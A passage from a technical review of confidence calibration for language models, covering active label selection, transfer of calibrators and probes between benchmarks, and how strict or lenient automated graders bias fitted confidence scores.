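Under random sampling, every answer gets a weight of 1. An answer gets a higher weight if it was less likely to be chosen than under random sampling.

### Tests on classifiers

With these weights, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to estimate the loss of image classifiers on simpler data sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They chose images using an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Using the classifier's own uncertainty was less reliable, and for one network trained on only 250 images it did worse than random sampling. An overconfident classifier has low uncertainty on its worst mistakes, so the method seldom selects them for labeling. The same would probably happen with overconfident language models.

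Ji and colleagues come closer to fitting a calibrator because they estimate the accuracy in each of ten score bins, which histogram binning also uses. Their method starts by assuming that the classifier's confidence is correct, but gives this assumption only as much weight as two labels per bin.

1. Draw a plausible accuracy for each bin from the current estimate and its uncertainty.
2. Find the bin where one more label would reduce the weighted variance most, and grade a random answer from it.
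3. Update that bin's estimate.

The table shows how far the ECE after 100 labels was from the ECE on the full test set, as a percentage of the full-set ECE.

| Data set | Random, no starting assumption | Random, with starting assumption | Active, with starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 66.0 | 40.8 | 22.1 |
| SVHN (images) | 108.2 | 80.6 | 36.6 |
| DBpedia (text) | 169.1 | 125.9 | 60.9 |
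| CIFAR-100 (images) | 25.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 24.7 | 22.3 | 28.7 |

Active selection roughly halved the error on three data sets and increased it on two. The starting assumption, which requires no labels, helped on all five.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, proposed active calibration. Their calibrator is a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an uncertainty estimate at every score. They suggested using that uncertainty to decide whether the next label should train the classifier or calibrate it, but left the idea for future work. They did test whether calibration makes the choice of training labels more efficient. They trained two decision forests on a stream of traffic scenes, recalibrating one at regular intervals, and requested a label whenever a forest was uncertain enough. The recalibrated forest used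 about 10% fewer labels and reached comparable accuracy.

In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) label the images with the highest estimated calibration error and report lower calibration error than with other selection rules. But they retrain the classifier on the new labels, so their results don't show how well the rule would work for a calibrator fitted to a fixed model.

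### Tests on language models

There is little direct evidence on language models. Three studies actively choose which of a model's answers to label, but they use the labels to estimate its average performance, not to fit a calibrator.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on text classification. A second model, given a few labeled examples in its prompt, predicted the tested model's log loss on each text, and texts with a higher predicted loss were more likely to be selected. With the weights above, the error of the estimated loss was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling, across models, data sets and budgets of up to 400 labels. The method did badly on one data set, of film reviews, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to incorrect labels. A plausible reason is that a mislabeled easy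 text distorts the estimate because it has both a large weight, from its low selection probability, and a large loss, from its wrong label.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to extend this method to free-text answers, but it did no better than random sampling. They attribute this to the weights on single answers. When the second model is sure of an answer that the tested model gets wrong, that answer is rarely sampled, but if it is sampled, its large weight makes it dominate the estimate.

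Their alternative gives every answer in a stratum the same weight. A smaller model answers each question ten times. Questions whose ten answers all agree form one stratum, and the rest are split into four strata by how much their answers vary. The method applies Neyman allocation, using the smaller model's agreement with itself in place of the unknown accuracy. In tests on Qwen and GPT-5.4 models with four sets of questions, the squared error with 70 labels was up to 28% lower than with random sampling, and the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision.

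Liu and colleagues also add 0.75 to every standard deviation so that each stratum gets enough labels. Since the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong label is at most 0.5, this moves the allocation much closer to proportional sampling. In the example with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.5, the low-score group would get 24% of the labels instead of 36%.

*AcTracer* (Huang and Song, 2024) also uses information from inside the model to choose questions. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial services usually withhold this information.

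### Human labels for checking an automated grader

When a language model does the grading, people may still label some answers to find out how often it errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, divide these human labels between correct and incorrect answers. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Both rates enter a formula that corrects the measured accuracy for grading errors. To make the corrected accuracy as precise as possible, Lee and colleagues recommend labels for $m_0$ incorrect and $m_1$ correct answers in the ratio

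$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of all test answers that the grader accepts. This is Neyman allocation in another form, simplified for a grader that is nearly always right. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Collect a small pilot set, for example ten correct and ten incorrect answers, and compare the grader's verdicts with the human labels.
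2. Estimate the two rates, adding one success and one failure to each count. If the grader rejects seven of the ten incorrect answers and accepts nine of the ten correct ones, the estimates are 8/12 and 10/12.
3. Apply the formula. If the grader accepts half of the test answers, the ratio is 1.41, so a budget of 200 becomes 117 incorrect and 83 correct answers.
4. Collect the remaining labels, keeping at least the pilot number of each type.

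In simulations with 200 labels, the algorithm gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split, but an equal split is a weak comparison. If the true rates are 0.7 and 0.9, a third of the answers are correct and the test set is very large, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of width 0.210 for an equal split and 0.198 for the algorithm's division of 117 and 83. A random sample of 200, with about 133 incorrect and 67 correct answers, would give a width of 0.190. The algorithm does worse than random sampling here because the grader makes many errors and accepts half of the answers when only a third are correct. If two thirds of the answers are correct, all three widths lie between 0.164 and 0.167.

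Another obstacle is that nobody knows whether an answer is correct until a person grades it. When a third of the answers are correct, finding 83 correct ones takes about 249 gradings, more than the budget of 200.

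## What does a reported calibration error mean when fitting and testing use the same kind of questions?

Calibration error after recalibration is usually measured on new questions from the benchmark that supplied the calibration set, which is the best case. The error can be several times larger on a single subject within that benchmark, and on a different benchmark the recalibrated scores can be worse calibrated than the raw ones.

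### One benchmark, split in two

In most papers, researchers fit the calibrator on one part of a benchmark and measure calibration on the other, as Shen did. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did the same with seven benchmarks in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used 7,473 training problems for fitting and 1,319 others for testing.

Some papers split their data by order or date instead of at random. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fitted Platt scaling on the first 30% of each data set and tested it on the remaining 70%. If a file lists its questions by subject, the two parts cover different subjects. For AIME, a mathematics contest, Yang and colleagues fitted on 918 problems from 1983 to 2023 and tested on 90 from 2024 to 2026. That is probably a harder test than a random split, since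 models may have seen the older problems in training.

A random split gives the fitting and test sets the same mix of subjects and, apart from chance, the same accuracy. The calibrator estimates $q(s)$, the share of correct answers at each score, for that mix. Any remaining test error comes from too few labels or a curve of the wrong shape, so a low calibration error is good evidence against both problems, but not evidence that $q(s)$ is the same for other questions.

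Much of the improvement can come from the benchmark's average accuracy alone. If a calibrator returns the same number $c$ for every answer and the accuracy is $\pi$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \pi(1-\pi) + (c - \pi)^2$$

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. They then asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the relative probability of "True" as its confidence score. Histogram binning, fitted and tested on MMLU, reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137. The model was right on 83.3% of the questions, so assigning 0.833 to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.139, achieving nearly all of the reduction without using the confidence score. The confidence score was more useful on TriviaQA, a set of short factual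 questions, where binning gave a Brier score of 0.209, compared with 0.236 for a constant.

SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, is a more extreme case. Yang and colleagues asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, and compared its reply with the share of correct answers in 100 attempts. Isotonic regression reduced the mean squared gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.467 to 0.027. But the model answered correctly only 3.1% of the time, so predicting 0.031 for every question would have given a mean squared gap of at most 0.030.

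### Errors that cancel between subjects

Suppose a model answers 500 algebra questions and 500 history questions, all with a confidence of 0.7.

| | Algebra | History | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The model is overconfident in algebra and underconfident in history, and the two errors cancel exactly. A calibrator fitted on all 1,000 answers would leave 0.7 unchanged, because 70% of the answers with that score are correct. A student who asks only about algebra would still get a wrong answer half the time, rather than the 30% the score implies. Fitting a separate calibrator for each subject would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

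The ECE of zero also depends on the equal mix of questions. If a share $w$ of the questions is algebra, ECE is $|0.4w - 0.2|$, which is 0.12 when 80% are algebra. The same model can therefore have different ECEs on two benchmarks that cover the same subjects in different proportions.

With the same bin edges throughout, the gap in each pooled bin is a weighted average of the subjects' gaps, in which positive and negative gaps offset each other. The pooled ECE therefore can't exceed the average of the subject ECEs, weighted by the number of answers:

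$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all}} \le \sum_d w_d\,\text{ECE}_d$$

With the same confidence bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) on a mixture of subjects can't be higher than the weighted average of the ECEs on the single subjects, so only the size of the difference has to be measured. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) measured it for Meta's LLaMA-65B on MMLU. The model looked well calibrated on all 57 subjects combined, but its ECE was higher on most of the single subjects. In another example, a mixture of five subjects had an ECE of 0.02, and each of the five had a higher ECE on its own. The highest was virology's, which was 250% higher, or about 0.07.

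Some of this difference is sampling noise, which inflates ECE far more on a single subject than on the whole pool. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make the MMLU curves jagged, but they report the same pattern with larger samples on XNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages and 10 genres. Simulating a calibrated model on each subject, as Khan and Misri did for their question groups, would show how much of the measured error is noise.

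Li and colleagues measured the effect on decisions using 2,000 test slices built from random mixtures of subjects. They used the pooled data to choose a confidence threshold above which 90% of answers should be correct, then checked whether the answers above it met that target in each slice. On MMLU, they did so in 64% of slices for PaLM2-Large and 59% for LLaMA-65B. On XNLI, the figure for PaLM2-Large was 55%. Rates not far above half are unsurprising, because a threshold that is exactly right on average will be too low for some slices and too high for others.

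Pooled recalibration can make calibration within slices worse. Applying the pooled curve to every MMLU slice raised PaLM2-Large's average ECE from 0.063 to 0.082. The same procedure slightly lowered average ECE for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, from 0.109 to 0.103, and for PaLM2-Large on XNLI, from 0.059 to 0.049.

Reporting ECE by subject can still hide errors, because they can also cancel within a subject. Fedorova and colleagues fitted a calibrator that corrects scores separately within each topic, and looked at computer-security answers with a calibrated confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, a gap of only 1.4 points. They had another model read the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before each answer. Where the reasoning treated several answers as plausible, accuracy was 50.0% at an average confidence of 75.6%. For the other 53 answers, accuracy was 90.6%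 at an average confidence of 76.4%. The percentages imply that the first group held only 34 answers, and Fedorova and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Even so, the first group's 25.6-point gap is about three times its standard error.

### Using a calibrator unchanged on another data set

Fedorova and colleagues also tested all twelve transfers between four benchmarks, fitting the calibrator on one benchmark and applying it unchanged to another. Qwen3-8B answered all the questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and PopQA consists of short factual questions, many about obscure people and things. The table gives the Brier scores for histogram binning.

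| | Tested on MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 21.1% |
| Raw scores | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Fitted on MMLU | 0.137 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| Fitted on MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.437 |
| Fitted on TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| Fitted on PopQA | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.319 | 0.148 |

Calibrators transferred between MMLU and MMLU-Pro with almost no loss in performance. But in five of the twelve transfers, all involving PopQA, the calibrator did worse than the raw scores.

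The differences in accuracy account for much of this. Suppose the score distribution for correct answers is the same on two benchmarks, and likewise for wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, moving to the second benchmark then shifts the logit of $q(s)$ by the difference between the logits of the two accuracies. From MMLU to PopQA the shift is −2.93, so a score with a calibrated confidence of 0.90 on MMLU has one of only 0.33 on PopQA. A calibrator fitted on MMLU does not correct for this shift, and the real score distributions also differ between benchmarks.

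The raw scores were also wrong in different directions on different datasets. Returning 1 for every answer on MMLU would give a Brier score of 0.167, better than the raw 0.233, so many correct answers must have had low raw scores. A calibrator fitted on MMLU has to raise those scores, but raising low scores does harm on PopQA, where four answers in five are wrong. Transferring a calibrator from TriviaQA to PopQA did help, reducing the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.242, although a calibrator fitted on PopQA itself reached 0.148.

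The experiments by Yeh and colleagues turned out better, and the direction of the errors is a likely reason. Their method calibrates confidence expressed in words such as "probably". It estimates a confidence for each answer, corrects it with Platt scaling, and has a language model rewrite the answer with hedging words to match. They used three data sets: MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (which tests reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA. They fitted Platt scaling on one and tested the result on all three, with five models. Their most reliable confidence score was the agreement between 20 sampled answers. The table shows how much the method, starting from that score, reduced a version of ECE adapted to confidence expressed in words.

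| Platt scaling fitted on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 57% | 45% |

Every transferred calibrator helped, and the one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 did slightly better on TruthfulQA than TruthfulQA's own. Average confidence exceeded average accuracy on all three data sets, by 0.33 on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA and by 0.18 on MMLU. SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA could therefore share a correction, while the correction fitted on MMLU was too weak for them. A transferred calibrator sometimes does better than the data set's own. Yeh and colleagues' explanation is that a data set with little overconfidence gives its own calibrator little to learn from, while one with strong overconfidence can supply a stronger correction.

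The evidence for this is weakest on MMLU, where the explanation matters most. Dividing the reported absolute reductions by the percentage reductions gives the ECE before calibration. On MMLU, it is 0.21 for the calibrator fitted on MMLU, 0.18 for the one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.33 for the one fitted on TruthfulQA. The starting error should not depend on the calibrator, so these three results can't be compared directly. The starting errors agree on the other two data sets.

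### Transferring a trained probe

Yang and colleagues tested more transfers, using linear probes, which are small models trained to predict from a language model's internal activations how often it will answer a question correctly. A probe for Qwen3-8B has one weight for each of 4,096 activations, so it can learn much more that is specific to its training questions than a calibrator with one or two parameters can. For each of three language models, Yang and colleagues trained probes on each of seven data sets and tested each probe on all seven. They measured the mean squared difference between the probe's prediction and the share of correct answers in 100 attempts.

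For Olmo-3-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K had a calibration error of 0.050 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, compared with 0.037 for a probe trained on MATH. On TriviaQA, the GSM8K probe's error was 0.292, compared with 0.110 for a probe trained on TriviaQA and 0.275 for confidences drawn at random between 0 and 1. On SimpleQA, the GSM8K probe's error was 0.604, compared with 0.313 for random confidences.

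Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well within a domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently outside it, though their results include failures within a domain too. SimpleQA and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but probes trained on SimpleQA did worse than random numbers on TriviaQA for all three models, with errors of 0.334, 0.426 and 0.569. The models answered 2 to 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 49 to 65% of TriviaQA questions, and a probe trained on answers that are almost all wrong will tend to predict failure everywhere. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on MATH also did worse than random numbers on AIME (0.253 against 0.237).

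Mixing training data helped on some test sets but not all. For Olmo-3-7B, a probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K had an error within 0.005 of the probe trained on that data set alone when tested on either one. On SimpleQA its error was 0.040, compared with 0.604 for the probe trained only on GSM8K. On MMLU its error was 0.130, worse than that of the probes trained only on TriviaQA (0.121) or only on GSM8K (0.114).

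### The calibration set can change which method wins

How well a method that needs labels appears to perform depends on the labels it receives. Li and colleagues tested temperature scaling twice on the same slices, choosing the temperature first from 20 labeled questions from each slice and then from the combined labeled training data of all subjects.

| Average ECE on slices | PaLM2-Large, XNLI | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU |
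|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Temperature from 20 labels | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Temperature from all subjects | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.099 |

Temperature scaling is worse than no scaling in all three columns when fitted on 20 labels, but equal or better in all three when fitted on the pooled labels. A paper that included only the 20-label version could conclude that temperature scaling harms language models. The fitting procedure probably also contributed to the poor result, since Li and colleagues picked the temperature that minimized ECE on the 20 questions, and ECE on so few questions is mostly noise.

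The size of a reported improvement also depends on which version of temperature scaling it is measured against. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, Li and colleagues report that their recalibrator, which uses unlabeled questions from the slice, reduced ECE by 16% compared with the stronger, pooled version. Compared with the 20-label version, the reduction would be 33%.

The choice of test data can reverse the ranking of two calibration methods. Fedorova and colleagues compared corrections fitted within topics with corrections fitted within groups defined by the model's written reasoning, such as answers where it expressed uncertainty. When both were fitted and tested on PopQA, the topic groups had the better Brier score, 0.114 against 0.125 (lower is better). When both were fitted on MMLU and tested on PopQA, the topic groups scored 0.468, worse than the raw scores, and the reasoning groups scored 0.245.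 The order also reversed for calibrators fitted on MMLU-Pro and on TriviaQA. Combining both kinds of group gave the best Brier score on every benchmark when fitting and testing used the same one, but the reasoning groups alone did better in eleven of the twelve transfers between benchmarks. A likely reason is that a topic learned from one benchmark may match few questions in another, while expressions of doubt look much the same in both.

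### What a paper needs to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a calibration error after recalibration:

- **The split.** The paper should name the source of the calibration questions and say whether the authors split them at random, by position in the file, by year or by subject.
- **Labels per method.** This includes the baselines, and the number of wrong answers among the labels. For a calibrator fitted separately by subject, the number per subject matters more than the total.
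- **Accuracy on both parts.** With these two numbers a reader can work out the Brier score of a constant confidence and see how much the fitted calibrator adds to it.
- **Raw results and the choice of measure.** ECE needs the number and type of bins, the number of test answers, and the value that a perfectly calibrated score would show by chance. A Brier score or log loss beside it helps to reveal errors that cancel, as in the algebra and history example.
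- **Results by slice.** Each subject needs its own ECE and number of questions, and the paper should state the proportions in which it mixed the subjects.
- **A transfer without refitting.** The most informative target is a data set where the model's accuracy is very different. The exchange between MMLU and MMLU-Pro would have made histogram binning look safe.
- **The grader.** Fedorova and colleagues accepted a short answer only if it matched a reference answer or a listed alias, while Yeh and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b judge correctness. Each choice produces its own errors in the labels, and a test set graded in the same way as the calibration set will not reveal them.

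## What happens to a calibrator when answers are graded wrongly?

Because a calibrator learns from the grader's labels, its confidence is too low if the grader rejects many correct answers and too high if it accepts many wrong ones. More labels from the same grader do not correct this. Researchers usually grade the test answers the same way, so the reported calibration error can be very low even when the confidence scores lead users to discard most of the correct answers.

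### The size of the bias

Let $a$ be the grader's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it marks correct, and $b$ its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers it marks correct. Among answers with score $s$, a fraction $m(s)$ is truly correct. The grader accepts a share $b$ of these and a share $a$ of the rest, so the share of answers labeled 1 is

$$q(s) = b\,m(s) + a\,(1 - m(s)) = a + (b-a)\,m(s)$$

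A calibrator flexible enough to fit the labels converges to $q(s)$, whatever $m(s)$ may be.

Suppose that a grader marks 58% of right answers as right and no wrong answers as right ($a = 0$ and $b = 0.58$). Answers that are right 90% of the time then get a calibrated confidence of 0.52, and answers that are right half the time get 0.29. No answer can get more than 0.58, so a user who accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 will accept none. For the answers that are right 90% of the time, the fitted confidence has a sampling error of about 0.05 with 100 labels and about 0.005 with 10,000. More labels therefore bring the estimate closer to 0.52, which is still 0.38 below the true accuracy.

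A grader that errs in both directions pulls confidence towards a middle value. If it misgrades 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 0.9 appears as 0.82, 0.1 appears as 0.18, and 0.5 stays the same.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive this formula for people who label data, and point out that averaging several labelers or taking a majority vote does not in general remove the bias. Three graders with $b = 0.58$ and independent mistakes would accept 62% of correct answers by majority vote, which raises the fitted value in the example only from 0.52 to 0.56. (Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve the formula for $m(s)$ instead.)

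Recalibrating on unreliable labels can be worse than not recalibrating. Hanada and Futami simulated unreliable labelers on four tabular datasets and fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and histogram binning to the averaged labels. Measured against the original labels, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 of the 12 cases. On mortgage data, Platt scaling raised it from 0.064 to 0.140. They also tested CIFAR-10N, a set of images with three human labels each. Histogram binning reduced ECE from 0.028 to 0.0045 when measured against the averaged human labels, but increased it when measured against the reference labels.

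The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every score, and the curve changes shape when they vary. Suppose exact match accepts no wrong answers, but accepts 80% of the correct answers at a high score, because confident answers tend to be short and standard, and only 40% at a low score. True accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 are then measured as 0.72 and 0.24, so the score seems to separate right answers from wrong ones much better than it does. If the acceptance rates are 50% at the high score and 80% at the low score, the measured accuracies are 0.45 and 0.48, and the high score appears less accurate than the low one.

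ECE can also miss a change from overconfidence to underconfidence, because it ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a small model with wrong labels in both its training data and the data used to fit its temperatures. With clean labels, the model's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong it was 4.6 points below, and with 40% wrong it was 24.3 points below. ECE was 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with 10% wrong. Each noisy setting had a single run, and the experiment does not separate the effect on the temperatures from the effect on training.

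### Choosing a calibrator with exact-match labels

Feng and colleagues studied whether to use a calibrator at all once it has been fitted. They compared several ways of giving each answer a probability: the model's stated confidence, Platt and isotonic maps of that confidence, and one constant for every answer. For one of the two models, they also had token probabilities.

1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B answered short factual questions from three data sets (NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). In a separate call, each model stated the probability that its answer was correct.
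2. Feng and colleagues fitted the maps on 107 questions, using exact match as the grader.
3. On 48 other questions, still with exact-match labels, they picked the rule with the lowest Brier score for each of the six combinations of model and data set. Four times this was a recalibrated score and twice the constant.
4. They froze these choices. Only then did two people label the 180 answers to the remaining 90 questions, with a third person settling disagreements.

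The labelers judged 141 answers correct or incorrect, and nearly all the others were refusals to answer. On these 141, the chosen rules looked 0.239 Brier points better than raw confidence under exact-match labels. Under human labels, they were 0.103 points worse (0.220 against 0.117 for raw confidence), with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166. Using only one labeler's verdicts makes this gap 0.114 or 0.130, depending on the labeler, so the result does not depend on how the disputes were settled.

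According to the human labels, 115 of the models' 141 answers (82%) were correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, so measured accuracy was 48%. The models' high stated confidence therefore looked like gross overconfidence, and the calibrators corrected for it even though most of it came from grading errors.

At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than raw confidence and 7.8 fewer wrong ones. At 0.5, they accepted 28.4 fewer correct answers and 2.8 fewer wrong ones. Lowering the threshold does not fix this. When Feng and colleagues made the chosen rules accept as many answers as raw confidence did, the rules let through 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for raw confidence. The harm depends on how much a mistake matters to the user. At a threshold of 0.9, which suits a user for whom one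 accepted mistake outweighs nine correct answers, the chosen rules did slightly better than raw confidence, but that result depends on 19 answers with a stated confidence of exactly 0.9.

The pilot was small, with 20 to 27 answers per combination. In one of the six combinations, DeepSeek on TriviaQA, the constant chosen with exact-match labels really was better than raw confidence. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions and a single rule for all combinations. They used exact-match labels to choose the isotonic map. On the 144 usable test answers, it was 0.121 better than raw confidence under those labels but 0.017 worse under human labels. The interval for the 0.017 difference runs from −0.031 to 0.060, and it would exclude zero only if the 32 refusals were counted as failures. The finding that exact-match labels exaggerate the benefit of recalibration is well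 supported, since they did so by a wide margin in both experiments. The evidence that recalibrated scores are actually worse than raw ones comes mainly from the pilot.

### Why some grading errors matter more than others

Feng and colleagues explain the reversal with an exact identity. Suppose rule A gives answer $i$ the confidence $p_i$ and rule B gives it $r_i$. Let $g_i$ be the grader's label, $y_i$ the human label, and $D$ the Brier score of A minus that of B, so that a negative $D$ favors A. The squared error of A is $p_i^2 - 2p_iy_i + y_i^2$. The last term is the same for both rules and cancels in $D$, and the first does not involve the label. Only the middle term changes when the grader's label replaces the human one, which gives

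$$D_{\text{grader}} - D_{\text{human}} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_i (p_i - r_i)(g_i - y_i)$$

Each grading error counts in proportion to the difference between the confidences the two rules assign to that answer, so an error has no effect where they agree.

One pilot answer was correct, but exact match rejected it. Raw confidence gave it 1.00 and the isotonic map 0.72. With the human label, the squared errors are 0 and 0.078, so the isotonic map is worse by 0.078. With the exact-match label they are 1 and 0.518, so the isotonic map is better by 0.482. The comparison has moved by 0.56 towards the isotonic map, which is twice the gap of 0.28. (The map can return more than 0.58 here because that figure is an average over two models and three data sets.)

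This one error moves the average over 141 answers by only 0.004, but all 48 errors were in the same direction and together moved it by 0.342. The identity implies that, on the correct answers exact match rejected, the confidence from the chosen rules was on average about 0.50 lower than the raw confidence.

A grader's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will mislead the choice between two rules. Feng and colleagues compared 48 combinations of two rules and a group of answers, with DeepSeek as the judge. When the judge scored answers on a five-point scale, its average errors favored the rule that humans did not prefer in 29 of the 48. When it only picked a type of error from a list and a program assigned the score, this happened in 4. The groups overlap, so these counts are better read as a description of the graders than as a statistical test.

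### Which graders are too strict and which too lenient

The same study measured eight common graders on 998 answers from EVOUNA, which collects answers by five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to questions from NQ and TriviaQA. The table gives each grader's average score for wrong and for correct answers, which serve as $a$ and $b$. The last two columns apply the bias formula to these averages. Token F1 measures word overlap with a reference, and containment checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer. BEM and PEDANTS are small models trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The three language-model judges take the question, the answer and the reference list as input. Feng and colleagues propose FactForm as a replacement.

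| Grader | Wrong answers ($a$) | Correct answers ($b$) | Fitted value at a true accuracy of 0.9 | Fitted value at a true accuracy of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.179 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.334 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.716 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.847 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.836 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.839 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
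| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.831 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.802 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.918 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

String matching is far too strict, and the learned equivalence models are mainly too lenient. Language-model judges with a reference list are more accurate but still reject one correct answer in five or six. Exact match did much worse here than in the pilot, where it accepted 58% of correct answers. The pilot prompt asked for a concise answer, whereas some EVOUNA answers are full sentences, so a grader's error rates depend on how the model phrases its answers. Half of the 998 answers came from those that EVOUNA marks incorrect, which probably overstates how often the strict graders would fail on a random sample.

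Judges given only a reference list are strict because the lists have gaps. In one set of 26 answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, Feng and colleagues' labelers found all of them factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Some references are also wrong, and an audit of 52 pilot questions found errors in 11 reference lists. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed items in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 percentage points on the revised items and from 45 to 36 on the whole benchmark.

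Without a reference answer, judges tend to be too lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that their ratings bunch near the top of the scale, because most responses seem strong in isolation. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that whether a reference helps depends on the task. In one test, a judge with the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect cases) of 0.919, against 0.645 for a judge with neither the reference nor background facts. For summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

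### FactForm

FactForm accepts a match with the references and looks for independent evidence when there is none. For each question, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches and condenses the results into a short factual note. It never sees the answer at this stage, so the answer cannot influence the evidence. In a separate call, the model then sees the answer and fills in a form with fixed options, and a program turns the form into a score:

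- An answer that matches a reference gets 1, a refusal 0, and a list of candidates without a choice 0.25.
- Any other answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
- If the note does not settle the matter, an answer vaguer than the reference gets 0.85 and one that covers only part of the question 0.6. For a different answer, the model's own knowledge decides between 0.75 (correct), 0.5 (unsure) and 0 (incorrect).
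- A false statement about the very thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25.

The final score is nine tenths of this result plus one tenth of the model's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. For the question about Ohio's largest city, the references list Cleveland, so exact match and the correct-or-incorrect judge both give "Columbus" 0. The note supports Columbus, and FactForm gives that answer 1.

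Feng and colleagues fixed their success criteria in advance and scored all 998 answers before anyone labeled them. People then labeled 400 answers: all 167 on which FactForm and a language-model judge disagreed, and a random 233 of the other 831, weighted to represent all 831. The labelers found 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect. FactForm's balanced error, the average of its error rates on wrong and correct answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of the eight other graders. Its AUROC was 0.985, and none of the others exceeded 0.930.

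FactForm's advantage comes from answers that the references wrongly reject. Among answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the simple correct-or-incorrect judge did better than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). The retrieved notes can also mislead FactForm. One described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so FactForm accepted "9" when the right answer was 8. The advantage also depends on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek, FactForm's balanced error on the answers that every grader scored was no lower than that of the reference-based judges.

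There is little evidence so far that better grading leads to a better calibrator. The only test on answers not used to develop FactForm took its confidences from Qwen3-8B. Judged by human labels, the Platt map was narrowly the best. Using FactForm or six of the eight other graders to select the map led to the isotonic map, whose Brier score was 0.002 worse. Using the other two, exact match and token F1, led to the constant, which was 0.042 worse. For selecting a calibrator, replacing plain string matching with any of the better graders mattered much more than which one was used.

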